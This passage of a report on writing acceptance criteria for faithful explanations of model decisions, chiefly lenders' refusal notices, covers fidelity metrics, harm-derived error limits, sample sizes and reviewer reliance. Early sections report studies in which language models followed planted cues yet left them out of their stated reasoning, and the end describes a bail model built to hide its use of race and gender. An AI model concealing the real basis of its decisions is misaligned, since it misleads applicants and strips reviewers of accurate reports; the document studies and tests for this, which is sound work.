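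On a second measure, based on exact Shapley values, Laya's more confident decisions had consistently but only slightly better explanations, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.25. These correlations are far too weak to justify checking only low-confidence cases. The audit tested word rankings, not written reasons, and its requests were much simpler than a loan file. Even so, it gives a lender no grounds for treating a probability of 0.99 as evidence that the reasons are right.

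### What a firm can measure through a closed interface

A firm can insert cues, change concepts or test whether explanations predict other decisions without having the model's weights. It does need permission to run many altered cases, and should run each one several times to avoid mistaking random variation for an effect. US bank supervisors left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance on model risk, so a bank has to choose these tests itself.

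The interface can still hide information the tester needs. If the vendor withholds the working text, the firm can judge only the visible answer. Rounding can also hide a word's effect. Jev rounds probabilities to two decimals, and Brom found that 71% to 79% of requests returned 1.00. If the probability is still 1.00 after the tester removes a word, the word may have had no effect or a large one that the rounding concealed. Brom could prove that at least one word or phrase supported the decision in 60% to 70% of cases, but could identify the most important one in only 17% to 21%. Statistical estimates didn't solve the problem. When Brom rounded Laya's probabilities in the same way, intervals meant to contain a word's true effect 90% of the time did so only 55% to 72% of the time.

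If a model's explanations pass an accuracy test on one task, that is weak evidence that they would pass on another. Mayne and colleagues found an average gain of 43% on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas. A pass also doesn't carry over to another model, since Dhoot and colleagues found that the point at which a model has to write down its working varies between models.

Even an update to the same model can change the result. Dhoot and colleagues tested successive training stages of OLMo-3, an open model. After one stage, it followed cues most often but was most open about them. After the next, it followed fewer cues but left more of those it followed out of its explanations, often by arguing for the cued answer. A vendor could say that update made the model more resistant to improper influence, even though the firm's explanations would become less complete.

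Explanations of a model's decisions may become inaccurate after an update even if the decisions barely change. Versions 1.13 and 1.14 of Jev agreed on about 99% of requests, but Brom estimated that the most influential word or phrase changed in 9% to 10% of them. A firm that compared only the decisions would approve the new version without noticing that many earlier explanations no longer applied.

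## Writing the requirement and testing it

An acceptance criterion is the complete written requirement that a firm's explanations must meet. For a lender's refusal notices, it must define a serious error, limit how often such errors may occur, and commit the lender to a response if they exceed that limit.

### What "fidelity of at least 0.9" leaves out

A vendor might promise a lender explanations with a fidelity of at least 0.9. That figure is meaningless unless the vendor specifies what fidelity measures and which applicants it covers. The surrogate model described earlier agreed with the original on 96% of all applicants, but on only 70% of the refused applicants who would receive its explanations.

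A high score can also come from an easy test. Arunkumar V counted an explanation as faithful if it disclosed at least one real reason for a refusal. The table shows how three language models scored on 210 refusals that each had several reasons.

| Model | Fidelity | Explanations that would have reversed the refusal if followed |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-8B | 0.96 | 65% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.92 | 67% |
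| Gemma-3-12B | 0.88 | 23% |

Two of these models would meet the vendor's promise, but applicants who relied on their explanations would have been refused again about a third of the time. About a quarter of the facts that Granite-4.2-8B cited had not caused the refusal, and its fidelity score didn't reflect this because the test only checked for one true reason.

### The parts of the criterion

Here is a complete criterion for a lender that uses the invented credit model.

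| Part | Example (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Use | Notices to applicants whom the credit model refuses |
| Claim | The named factors were enough for the refusal, and the model would have approved the applicant without them |
| Materially unfaithful notice | A notice with any of the three errors listed below |
| Metric and reference value | The live model's results on altered records; the reference person has low debt, no missed payments and a long history |
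| Population | Every notice of this kind sent in the quarter |
| Statistic | The failure rate, overall and in the worst group |
| Limit | 2% |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Stability | For at least 95% of notices, ten reruns with new random seeds name the same factors |
| Consequence of failing | The lender stops using the software's reasons until a new sample passes |

The lender has to choose the claim because a list of reasons doesn't specify one, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues. With the claim in the table, a notice is materially unfaithful if at least one of these statements is true:

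- It names a factor that the model did not use or that lowered the applicant's risk.
- The model would approve someone who has only the named factors in common with her and otherwise matches the reference person.
- The model would still refuse her if every named factor had its reference value.

For the applicant with all three problems, a notice that names high debt and missed payments passes. Those two factors alone give a risk of 0.80, which is a refusal, and removing both gives 0.15, which is an approval. A notice that names high debt and a short history fails because those two alone give 0.35, which is too low for a refusal. A notice that names only debt also fails when either debt or missed payments was enough for a refusal, because the model would still refuse the applicant without the debt.

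US regulators have not written a rule this specific. *CFPB applies adverse action notification requirement* (2024), an article by the US law firm Skadden, notes that the official commentary on choosing reasons had not changed materially in more than 20 years and had not been updated for AI models.

The tester should start from the words in the notice and work back to the model's inputs. Blattner and colleagues report that lenders often automate the translation of inputs into standard phrases, and that the phrases depend on each lender's judgement. If the software correctly selects "balance on revolving accounts" but the notice says "too many recent applications", a test of the software's output would miss the error.

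Lenders must also be able to meet the rule. In the same study, changing the four named inputs rarely got a refused applicant approved by the complex models, so many honest notices about such a model may break the third part of the rule. One remedy is to treat related inputs as a single factor. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* groups an applicant's revolving balance, credit limit and utilisation. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so changing one of the three alone would create an impossible record. If many notices still fail in a pilot, the lender can name more factors or make a weaker claim, for instance that the named factors account for most of the difference in score.

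The reference person in the table has none of the three problems because, as shown earlier, a reference person with high debt would hide the fact that a notice left out debt. A lender that uses real approved applicants as the reference must also specify how it selects them, since the selection can change the leading reason, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence* showed in a simulation.

The population should be the notices the lender sends, except for refusals that come from a fixed rule, such as one against lending to anyone with a bankruptcy. The model's score is not the reason for those refusals, and the lender can check their notices directly against the rule. The lender may also want to run extra tests on people just above the cut-off, who have the best chance of using the reasons to get approved, but it should report those results separately so that they don't distort the overall rate.

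The failure rate is a better statistic than an average score. An average of 0.95 can mean that every notice scores 0.95, or that 95% of notices score 1 and the rest score 0, which leaves one applicant in 20 with a worthless explanation. A quantile requirement, such as "95% of notices must score at least 0.8", avoids this problem because it limits the failure rate, in this case to 5%. Even a failure rate can hide a badly served group. If 90% of applicants have a failure rate of 1% and the other 10% have a rate of 11%, the overall rate is 2%.

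The requirement needs a separate line on stability because a notice can meet the rule by luck when the software's choice of factors depends on random numbers. The tester compares which factors the notice names in each rerun and ignores their order.

Failing the test must have a consequence, or the limit is only a target. Refused applicants still have a right to a notice while the lender fixes the problem, so the lender needs a fallback, such as an older scorecard whose reasons it can check. The lender should also send a corrected notice to anyone whose notice it finds is wrong, even when the sample as a whole passes.

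### Scaling a raw score

When a lender compares explanation tools, it often has a raw score and no way to tell whether the score is good. It can place the score between the result of a random explanation and the best attainable result:

scaled score = (raw − random) / (best − random)

A scaled score of 0 means the explanation is no better than a random one, and 1 means it is as good as possible. The table gives the scaled score for each of the three possible two-factor notices for the refused applicant.

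| Named factors (illustration) | Comprehensiveness, higher is better | Scaled | Sufficiency, lower is better | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, missed payments | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Debt, short history | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.35 |
| Missed payments, short history | 0.55 | −1.25 | 0.60 | −0.65 |
| Average of the three | 0.63 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |

The notice that omits missed payments has a comprehensiveness of 0.65, which is 93% of the best possible score. Its scaled score is only 0.25 because a random choice scores almost as well, and on sufficiency the notice scores worse than a random choice.

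Scaling also lowers the nearest-neighbour scores from Blattner and colleagues. If the best possible result is for the complex models to refuse every neighbour, positive SHAP values score 0.88 instead of 0.96, and LIME scores 0.15 instead of 0.72. The worst LIME tool, with 58% of neighbours refused, scores −0.27. The SHAP tools would therefore meet a requirement of 0.9 before scaling, but their average would fail it afterwards.

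The best attainable score can be hard to find. Choosing four inputs from 44 gives 135,751 possible lists for each applicant, which a computer can check, but choosing four from 652 gives about 7.5 billion. A lender with a large model has to use the best list a search finds, and a poor search will make the tool under test look better than it is. The formula also fails for an applicant whose best and random scores are equal, so averaging the raw scores over many applicants before scaling is safer.

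A failure rate also needs to be compared with the rate for notices chosen at random. In the invented model, two of the three possible two-factor notices break the lender's rule, so a failure rate of 2% is far better than chance. If random notices rarely broke the rule, the same 2% would be weak evidence that the tool is accurate.

### Deriving the limit from harm

If a share u of notices is materially unfaithful and each one causes an average harm of h, the expected harm per notice is u × h. A lender that tolerates an expected harm of at most T per notice therefore needs

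u_max = T / h

The harm h is the extra cost of receiving the wrong reasons, not the cost of being refused. Suppose 10% of the people who receive an unfaithful notice waste $1,000 each on fixing the wrong problem, and another 5% lose $1,000 each because they don't discover an error in their credit record. The average harm is then $150. If the lender tolerates an average harm of $3 per notice, the limit on unfaithful notices is 3/150, or 2%. The formula assumes nobody catches unfaithful reasons before the notice goes out, so human review can change the limit.

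| Harm per unfaithful notice (illustration) | Limit if T is $3 | Unfaithful notices allowed among 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 6% | 3,000 |
| $150 | 2% | 1,000 |
| $500 | 0.6% | 300 |
| $1,500 | 0.2% | 100 |

The total expected harm is $150,000 in every row. The limit depends heavily on h, which the lender will know only roughly. If h could plausibly be anything from $50 to $500, the lender should use $500, because applicants bear the harm if the estimate is too low.

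An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. If 1% of unfaithful notices cost the applicant $10,000 and the rest cost about $50, the average is about $150. The lender could set a separate, stricter limit on the errors that cause the largest losses.

T is harder to defend than h because, in setting it, the lender decides how much harm other people should bear. The lender saves money by tolerating errors, while the applicants harmed by those errors have no say. A named senior person should therefore approve T and record the reasons. An annual total such as $150,000 makes the decision clearer than $3 per notice.

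### Harms without a price

Some harms don't fit the formula. Congress required reasons for refusals partly to deter discrimination. *Navigating Disagreement* quotes the legislative history, according to which lenders will be discouraged from discriminating "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions". If a lender can refuse an applicant because of race and give a harmless reason instead, the requirement no longer deters discrimination. That harms more people than the one who received the notice, and no reasonable dollar figure represents the harm.

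For such errors, the lender can set a limit of zero, but sampling can't prove that it meets that limit. If a random sample of n notices contains no errors, the lender can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n. It should therefore check every notice for these errors. For example, software can rerun the decision without each sensitive input, such as the default rate at the applicant's college, and hold back the notice if the decision changes but the notice doesn't name that input. This check would still miss sensitive information that the model infers from other inputs.

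US credit law doesn't let lenders trade accuracy for lower costs either, so a lender that sends an applicant a wrong notice can't defend itself by showing that it met the 2% limit.

### Other ways to set the limit

A lender that doesn't trust its estimate of harm can ask a panel to set the limit. The panel could include complaint handlers, borrowers' advisers and the lender's own modellers. Its members should read real examples of unfaithful notices and write down their limits separately before they discuss them. A panel can take account of harms that have no price, but its limit depends on who the members are.

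The lender could instead require the new model's notices to be no worse than those from its existing scorecard, with both judged by the same rule. This avoids choosing a number and compares the new system with a realistic alternative. But the old notices may be poor, and a lender that never validated them, like the car-loan companies the CFPB examined, can't know whether they are a good benchmark.

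Comparing the two systems also takes more testing than checking one against a fixed limit. Suppose both have a true failure rate of 2%, and the lender wants to show that the new system's rate is no more than one percentage point higher. To have an 80% chance of showing this with 95% confidence, the lender would need to check about 2,400 notices from each system.

### Numerical limits that others have published

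US regulators offer no minimum accuracy figure to copy. The CFPB's examiners told the car-loan companies to test and validate their methods for identifying principal reasons. The companies reported on their validation work, but the CFPB published no pass mark. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance on model risk refers to a bank's own "established performance thresholds" but doesn't suggest any.

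Published numbers include the 95% precision that Ribeiro and colleagues used for rules and the R² of 0.9 in Visani and colleagues' example for LIME. Neither group derived its number from the harm that a wrong explanation causes.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing company, has a numerical limit in a commercial product. According to AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, its SageMaker Clarify software raises an alert when a score called NDCG falls below 0.90. The score compares the order of importance of a model's inputs in live data with their order in the training data:

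NDCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ)/log₂(i + 1) ÷ Σ a(fᵢ)/log₂(i + 1)

Here a is an input's attribution in the training data, fᵢ is the input ranked i-th in the training data, and f′ᵢ is the input ranked i-th in the live data. If the ranking hasn't changed, the score is 1.

This measures drift, not fidelity, so an explanation method that is wrong in the same way every month would score 1. The limit is also lenient for a model with few inputs. For example, the average attributions in the invented model's training data might be 0.40 for debt, 0.30 for missed payments and 0.05 for a short history.

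| Order in live data (illustration) | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, missed payments, short history | 1.00 | No |
| Debt, short history, missed payments | 0.95 | No |
| Missed payments, debt, short history | 0.94 | No |
| Missed payments, short history, debt | 0.87 | Yes |
| Short history, missed payments, debt | 0.72 | Yes |

A different input can become the most important one without triggering an alert. When the software does find a violation, the record doesn't identify which input's importance changed, because the score covers all the inputs together, according to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*. An alert is a good reason to retest the notices, but a lender can't cite the 0.90 as evidence that the notices are accurate.

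Standards bodies such as ISO/IEC and IEEE also publish documents on explainable AI. A lender that relies on one should check whether it sets a limit or only describes methods.

### How many notices to test

If the true failure rate is 2%, the chance that a random sample of n notices contains no failures is 0.98ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 149, so a lender that tests 149 notices and finds no failures can be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%. A limit of 1% requires 299 notices, and a limit of 0.2% requires 1,497.

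If the lender wants to allow one failure, it must count the samples with exactly one as well:

0.98ⁿ + n × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest sample that satisfies this is 236. Larger samples cost more, but they give a good process a better chance of passing.

| Failures allowed | Sample for a 2% limit | Sample for a 1% limit | Chance of passing the 2% test if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 0.5% |
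|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 299 | 22% | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 473 | 32% | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 628 | 39% | 79% |

A lender whose true failure rate is 0.5%, a quarter of the limit, would still fail the smallest test more than half the time. Failing therefore means only that the lender hasn't shown that its rate is below 2%, and the criterion should put the burden of showing this on the lender.

The lender must choose the number of allowed failures before it starts. Suppose it tests 149 notices, finds one failure, and then tests another 87 to reach 236, the sample size for a test that allows one failure. If the lender allows this extension, a process with a true failure rate of 2% would pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

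The calculations also require a random sample. If staff pick the notices, or leave out cases that are hard to check, the results apply only to the kinds of notices they tested. A lender that sends a few hundred notices a year may find it simpler to test them all.

### Testing each group

A sample of 149 notices is too small to test the 2% limit for a group that receives 10% of all notices. It would include about 15 notices for that group, and even if all 15 passed, the group's failure rate could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. To apply the limit to every group, the lender has to draw a separate sample of at least 149 notices from each one.

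Testing many groups makes it harder for a good process to pass. With five groups and a true failure rate of 0.5% in each, the chance that all five pass with no failures is about 2%. With 313 notices from each group and two failures allowed, the chance rises to only 31%. A lender that wants a realistic chance of passing needs even larger samples or a lower failure rate. It shouldn't combine small groups instead, since good results in one could hide poor results in another.

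A lender may also have no record of its applicants' race. Blattner and colleagues inferred minority status in their study. Wrong guesses put some applicants in the wrong group, which tends to make a real gap between groups look smaller.

### Correcting for errors in the test

The test itself can be wrong, for instance when an altered record describes a person who couldn't exist. Its sensitivity is the share of unfaithful notices that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable notices that it passes. Tests with planted answers can supply estimates of both. The share of notices that the test flags is then

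flagged = sensitivity × u + (1 − specificity) × (1 − u)

With a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.99 and a true failure rate of 2%, this is 0.018 + 0.0098, or 2.8%. More than a third of the flagged notices are false alarms. To recover the true rate, the lender can reverse the formula:

u = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives 0.0178/0.89, which is 2%.

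False alarms cause trouble when the limit is low. Even if every notice were faithful, this test would flag 1% of them, and a sample of 149 would have only a 22% chance of containing no flags. The correction is also sensitive to small errors in the estimates. If the true rate were 2% and the specificity were 0.98, the test would flag 3.8% of notices, and a lender that assumed a specificity of 0.99 would calculate a rate of 3.1%. To show that the specificity is above 0.99, the lender would need to run the test on at least 299 notices known to be faithful and get no false alarms.

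Having someone investigate every flagged notice is often easier. If the investigation reliably clears the false alarms, only missed errors need correcting for. At a sensitivity of 0.90, a true rate of 2% would appear as 1.8%, and the number of notices that must be sampled without a failure would rise from 149 to 165. At a sensitivity of 0.50, it would rise to 299. The investigators shouldn't know how close the sample is to failing, or they may be tempted to clear the last few flags.

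A test's sensitivity also depends on the kind of error planted. A test with a sensitivity of 0.90 for omitted factors may have a much lower sensitivity for misleading wording.

### Committing to the rule in advance

If a process that should fail had a 5% chance of passing each of five unrelated metrics, a lender that tried all five would have a 23% chance of getting at least one pass. Real metrics overlap, so the actual chance would be lower, but the lender could raise it by also varying the reference person, the population and the definition of a factor.

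The lender should therefore write down the whole criterion, with a date and the reasons for each choice, before it draws the sample. In the same document, it should explain how it will draw the sample and which notices, if any, it may exclude. Any pilot should use different notices, because a rule adjusted to suit a particular sample will make that sample look good. The lender can change the rule if it later finds a fault, but it should keep the old version and test the new one on a fresh sample.

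Someone other than the team that built the explanations should hold the document and run the test. The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends that the experts who challenge a bank's models be independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. For the tester, that standing has to include the power to stop the notices.

### Monitoring and retesting

A test result applies only to the system that the lender tested. The lender should repeat the full test whenever it retrains the credit model or changes the explanation software, the applicants it uses as a reference, the table of standard phrases or the language model that writes the notices. The guidance advises banks to validate a model before its first use. If an urgent need prevents this, it suggests controls such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

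Failure rates can also rise without any change to the system, for example when a new marketing campaign attracts applicants unlike those in earlier samples. A small monthly sample can detect a large rise, such as an increase from 0.5% to 5% for a lender that checks 50 notices a month.

| Rule for raising an alarm (illustration) | Chance of an alarm in a month at 5% | Chance of a false alarm in a month at 0.5% |
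|---|---|---|
| One or more failures | 92% | 22% |
| Two or more failures | 72% | 3% |

If the lender waits for two failures, it has a 92% chance of catching the problem within two months and raises few false alarms. An alarm should lead to a full test, because 50 notices are too few to show whether the rate is above or below 2%. A smaller rise, say from 0.5% to 2%, would often go unnoticed for months, so the lender should also repeat the full test at fixed intervals.

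### Vendor models with closed internals

Testing the example criterion doesn't require access to the model's internals. For each notice, the tester runs the model on the applicant's own record, on a record with only the named factors, on one without them, and on up to four records that each have a single factor removed. That makes at most seven runs per notice, or at most 2,191 for a sample of 313 notices.

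The lender needs the vendor's permission to submit altered records, and the contract should grant it. The lender also needs the model's scores, because "approve" or "refuse" alone won't show whether a factor lowered the applicant's risk. The contract should require the vendor to give notice of every update. To catch unannounced updates, the lender can submit the same set of records every week and compare the scores with earlier ones.

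The Federal Reserve's guidance accepts that vendors may withhold their code, data or methods, but it still recommends that banks validate vendor models and monitor their results. If a bank has a model customised, it should document and justify the changes. A vendor's fidelity score measured on another lender's applicants can't replace this work.

If the vendor refuses to score altered records, the lender can use the nearest-neighbour test instead, but that test can't separate a named factor from others closely correlated with it. The lender then can't show that its notices meet the example criterion, and it should treat the test as failed.

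## How the requirement should change with stakes and human review

The 2% limit in the example criterion assumes that an unfaithful notice costs an applicant $150 on average and that nobody reviews it before it goes out. Other decisions can cause far more harm and call for a stricter limit. Many firms also have an employee check the model's decision, which can justify a looser or stricter limit depending on how the employee uses the explanation.

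### What makes the stakes high

Stakes depend on how severe the harm is, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people it affects and whether they can contest the decision. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors' *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) suggests similar criteria for rating an insurer's AI systems. They include whether a system affects vulnerable customers, whether the law requires people to buy the insurance, and whether customers can find out how the system reached its decision and get it reversed. Unlike the US bank guidance on model risk, the paper treats harm to policyholders separately from harm to the insurer.

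The average harm from an unfaithful explanation, h, is higher when a decision has more severe consequences and lower when it can be reversed in time. A driver who gets a corrected premium a month later loses little, but a family that wins its mortgage appeal after another buyer has bought the house may have gained nothing.

A right to contest also lowers h, but by less than it seems to, because people use the explanation to decide whether to contest. Suppose the refused applicant in the invented credit model never missed a payment, but her bank recorded the missed payments by mistake. If her letter cites only high debt and a short credit history, she has no reason to check the payment record. A firm estimating h should therefore count only the appeals that people would bring despite a false explanation.

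The number of people affected doesn't change the harm per notice, so it matters only if the firm caps its total harm. If a lender tolerates $150,000 of harm a year across 50,000 notices, its tolerated harm per notice (T) is $3 and its limit is 2%. With 500,000 notices and the same cap, T falls to $0.30 and the limit to 0.2%. With only 5,000 notices, the limit rises to 20%, even though a false letter hurts an applicant just as much. A firm can avoid this by setting both a total cap and a maximum T, then using whichever gives the lower limit.

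### Explainability as a matter of degree

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, argues that explainability comes in degrees. A supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent", and how much explainability is enough depends on the context and the supervisor's needs.

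A review of guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US (regulators have since replaced the main US document) found that many never mention explainability. Their rules on documentation and validation are still hard to follow without it. The guidelines also set the strictest requirements for risky models, and a model counts as riskier if it is complex and has an important use. Explainability therefore matters most for complex models with important uses, even though complex models are the hardest to explain.

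Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that firms set a standard of explainability for each use, taking into account how critical the use is and how complex the model is. The standard would typically be higher when customers or regulators are likely to need an explanation, or when a wrong output could have serious consequences. A firm might need several explanation methods for a complex model, because one may not be informative enough and different people need different explanations.

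*Why the biggest AI challenge may be explaining what it does*, an article from Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, reports similar views from an industry forum. Participants agreed that the right level of explanation depends on what needs explaining, to whom, how material the use is and how complex the model is. They also thought that extremely complex models might not suit some uses. The article presents these as participants' views, not regulatory guidance.

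Complexity belongs in these lists because it makes the limit on unfaithful notices harder to meet. It doesn't change the limit itself, since a false reason harms an applicant as much whether the model has three inputs or a thousand. A firm should find out how hard the limit will be to meet before it chooses the model.

### Waivers for better models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also want supervisors to recognise that a complex model may perform better than one that is easier to explain. As a first step, supervisors could make developers justify choosing a complex model by showing how much it improves on simpler ones in various scenarios.

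Supervisors could then go further and allow a complex model that falls short of the explainability standard, provided that its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. This waiver would apply only where the shortfall is limited, and supervisors would consider how risky the use is. The firm would also need safeguards:

- frequent tests of whether the model's outputs are stable and repeatable, including tests by third parties
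- continuous monitoring of the outputs
- stronger data governance, risk management and human oversight
- circuit breakers that automatically stop the model in extreme or unexpected conditions
- for high-impact uses, readiness to withdraw the model quickly if a flaw appears

When banks use such models to calculate the capital they must hold, supervisors could restrict the models to certain types of risk or set a stricter minimum for the results.

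A waiver can be worthwhile. Suppose a complex model refuses 200 fewer creditworthy people a year than a simple one, and each wrong refusal costs the applicant $3,000. The complex model also raises the share of unfaithful notices from 1% to 3% of the 50,000 sent. The better decisions save applicants $600,000 and the extra 1,000 unfaithful notices cost them $150,000, so banning the complex model would increase the total harm.

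But most of the people who gain are not the ones who receive false reasons. A US lender also owes each refused applicant accurate reasons, however well its model performs. The proposed safeguards do little for those applicants, because neither would detect software that names the wrong reason in every refusal letter. A repeatability test shows whether the model gives consistent outputs, and a circuit breaker stops a model that behaves unexpectedly.

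IAIS suggests a similar trade-off for insurers. If a system that processes images or video is hard to explain, the insurer can compensate with human oversight or better data management. Where the risks are high or the explanation tools are limited, insurers could use a simpler model. A simpler model is safer for high-stakes decisions, because human oversight can compensate for a poor explanation only if reviewers can judge the case without that explanation.

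The Opinion on AI governance from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, also covers explainability and human oversight, and lets insurers adapt their measures to each system (EIOPA, 2025). According to the law firm William Fry, it excludes systems that the AI Act prohibits or classes as high-risk.

### Keeping fidelity fixed and limiting simplification

Another approach is to hold every explanation to the same standard of truth but allow less simplification as the stakes rise. For the refused applicant in the invented model, a firm could give any of these explanations:

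- High debt and missed payments were the main reasons.
- Low debt or no missed payments would have led to approval.
- The formula, the cut-off and her own values, so that she can recalculate the score.

All three are true, and each gives her more information than the one before. A letter listing high debt and a short history as the main reasons would be unacceptable even for a trivial decision.

This approach is consistent with NIST's view that a short explanation can be accurate. It also limits the "Explanatory AI" that Meske and colleagues propose, which favours plausibility in context over exhaustive detail "where appropriate". Explanations may leave out detail, but they may not add a plausible reason that the model didn't use. Meske and colleagues themselves ask how such explanations can stay faithful, and who is responsible when imperfect ones inform high-stakes decisions.

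A more detailed explanation also contains more claims that can be false. IAIS gives a sample letter, based on SHAP values, in which driving history had a "40% impact" on a customer's premium. A similar letter to the refused applicant would give debt a 53% impact, because its Shapley value is 0.40 out of a total of 0.75. She would be wrong to read this as the effect of clearing her debt, which would remove 0.60 of the 0.75, or 80%. A firm that adds percentages to its letters must define and test them.

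Any process for writing explanations will sometimes produce false ones, so a firm needs a limit on the failure rate even when the standard of truth is fixed. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% takes about ten times as many test notices as showing that it is below 2%. The larger test is hard to justify for an advertisement but easy to justify for a benefit claim. A firm can therefore define a false explanation the same way everywhere but set a stricter failure limit and require more detail when the stakes are higher.

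### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks firms should make high-stakes decisions with models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or scorecards, rather than models that need separate explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases.

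Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of well-structured, meaningful inputs. In one of her examples, a model with three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. She suggests banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs as well. A weaker version of her proposal would require firms that sell a black-box model to report how accurate readable alternatives are.

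Later evidence partly supports her. *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens, 2023) compared the two kinds of model on nearly 100 datasets and found similar accuracy on almost 70% of them. On the rest, the more transparent models were less accurate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the European Banking Authority sees a trade-off between performance and explainability, while a Canadian report says that complex models don't always predict better. They also cite a 2025 paper on credit default that proposes constraining a model's logic during training to improve both its predictions and its readability.

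The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a US think tank, told NIST that there is often a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. It imagined one weather forecasting system that is right nine times out of ten but gives no reasons, and another that is right seven times out of ten and explains itself. The example shows why someone might prefer the first system, but it isn't evidence of how often firms face that choice. A lender can find out whether it does by training a readable model on its own data and comparing its accuracy with that of a less readable one.

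A readable model doesn't solve every problem with explanations. A lender can see the invented model's formula and still not know how to divide the interaction's effect among the inputs. A scorecard that only adds points avoids that problem, because each input has its own effect. A long scorecard may still be hard to follow, since people can understand only about seven rules at once, according to research that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite. The table that turns inputs into standard phrases can contain errors whatever model the lender uses. A lender with a readable model should therefore still test its letters, although it has fewer sources of error to look for.

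### Adding review to the harm formula

Review can loosen the limit because a reviewer may notice a false explanation and correct it. If reviewers catch a share c of the materially unfaithful explanations in time, only the remaining 1 − c cause the harm h.

Review can also tighten the limit, because a false explanation may mislead the reviewer. Suppose the model refuses someone it should have approved. A reviewer who would otherwise have corrected the decision may read a convincing reason and uphold it. Let r be the chance that an unfaithful explanation has this effect, and g the harm that results. The limit becomes

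u_max = T / ((1 − c)h + rg)

With T at $3 and h at $150, a catch rate of 0.5 raises the limit from 2% to 4%. If r is 0.05 and g is $3,000, the limit at the same catch rate falls to 1.3%, which is stricter than the 2% limit without review.

The value of r depends on how often the decisions are wrong:

r = w × (k₁ − k₂)

Here w is the share of decisions that are wrong. Reviewers correct a share k₁ of those when the explanation is faithful and k₂ when it is unfaithful. If 10% of decisions are wrong, and reviewers correct 60% of them with a faithful explanation but only 10% with an unfaithful one, r is 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.10), or 0.05.

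Review justifies a looser limit only if rg is less than ch. In the example, review catches half the false explanations, and upholding a wrong refusal does 20 times as much harm as an unfaithful letter, so r would have to be below 0.025. Even a small chance of misleading the reviewer can therefore cancel the benefit of catching false explanations.

The formula leaves out false explanations that lead reviewers to overturn correct decisions. A firm that finds many such explanations should add a similar term for them. The formula also assumes that the reviewer and the applicant see the same explanation. If the reviewer gets a detailed attribution and the applicant gets a letter, the firm has to test both.

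### Experiments on reliance

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested how explanations affect people's judgement. They recruited 327 people to decide whether tweets were offensive, and 286 gave valid data. Each person first labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled the same tweets again after seeing an AI system's answers. The researchers told them only that the second set was "very similar".

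The systems were 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. Some participants saw a faithful explanation, which highlighted the four words that most influenced the system's answer. Others saw four words highlighted at random, or no explanation. The researchers checked fidelity by giving each system only the highlighted words. The systems repeated at least 97% of their original answers when given the words from the faithful explanations, and 72% to 77% when given the random words.

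The table shows how often people switched from a correct label to the system's wrong one, as a share of the times they could have.

| Accuracy of the system | Faithful explanation | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 36% | 17% | 6% |
| 76% | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| 3% | 7% | 7% | 9% |

With the most accurate system, people who saw faithful explanations followed its mistakes six times as often as people who saw no explanation. High fidelity therefore doesn't stop reviewers from relying on a model too much. The people who saw explanations also reported less trust in the system, so a firm can't measure reliance by asking reviewers how much they trust the model.

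The 36% is a rough figure because each condition had only about 32 people, and those using the most accurate system each had about one chance to follow a mistake. Papenmeier and colleagues also call their measure of behaviour ambiguous and note its high variance.

The experiment also doesn't give a usable value for r. Random highlights misled fewer people than faithful explanations did, which would make r negative if taken literally. But random highlights often look like nonsense, whereas a false reason for refusing credit can look sensible. Papenmeier and colleagues left open whether people would accept explanations that look meaningful but don't reflect the model.

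The bottom row doesn't support the Center for Data Innovation's suggestion that users of highly accurate systems may be difficult to mislead. The Center based this on people distrusting the inaccurate system whatever explanation it gave, but anyone can see that a system is bad if it gets 97% of tweets wrong. A credit model is usually right, so the top row is the better comparison. A credit reviewer also has a harder task, since she can't tell from the file whether an applicant will repay.

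*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found a similar pattern with an AI system about as accurate as the people it advised. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews or answered questions from a law-school admission test. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve their results compared with showing only the AI's confidence.

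Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested explanations that look sensible but mislead. They asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a bail model should and shouldn't use. The students most wanted it to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but not earlier jail terms or missed court dates.

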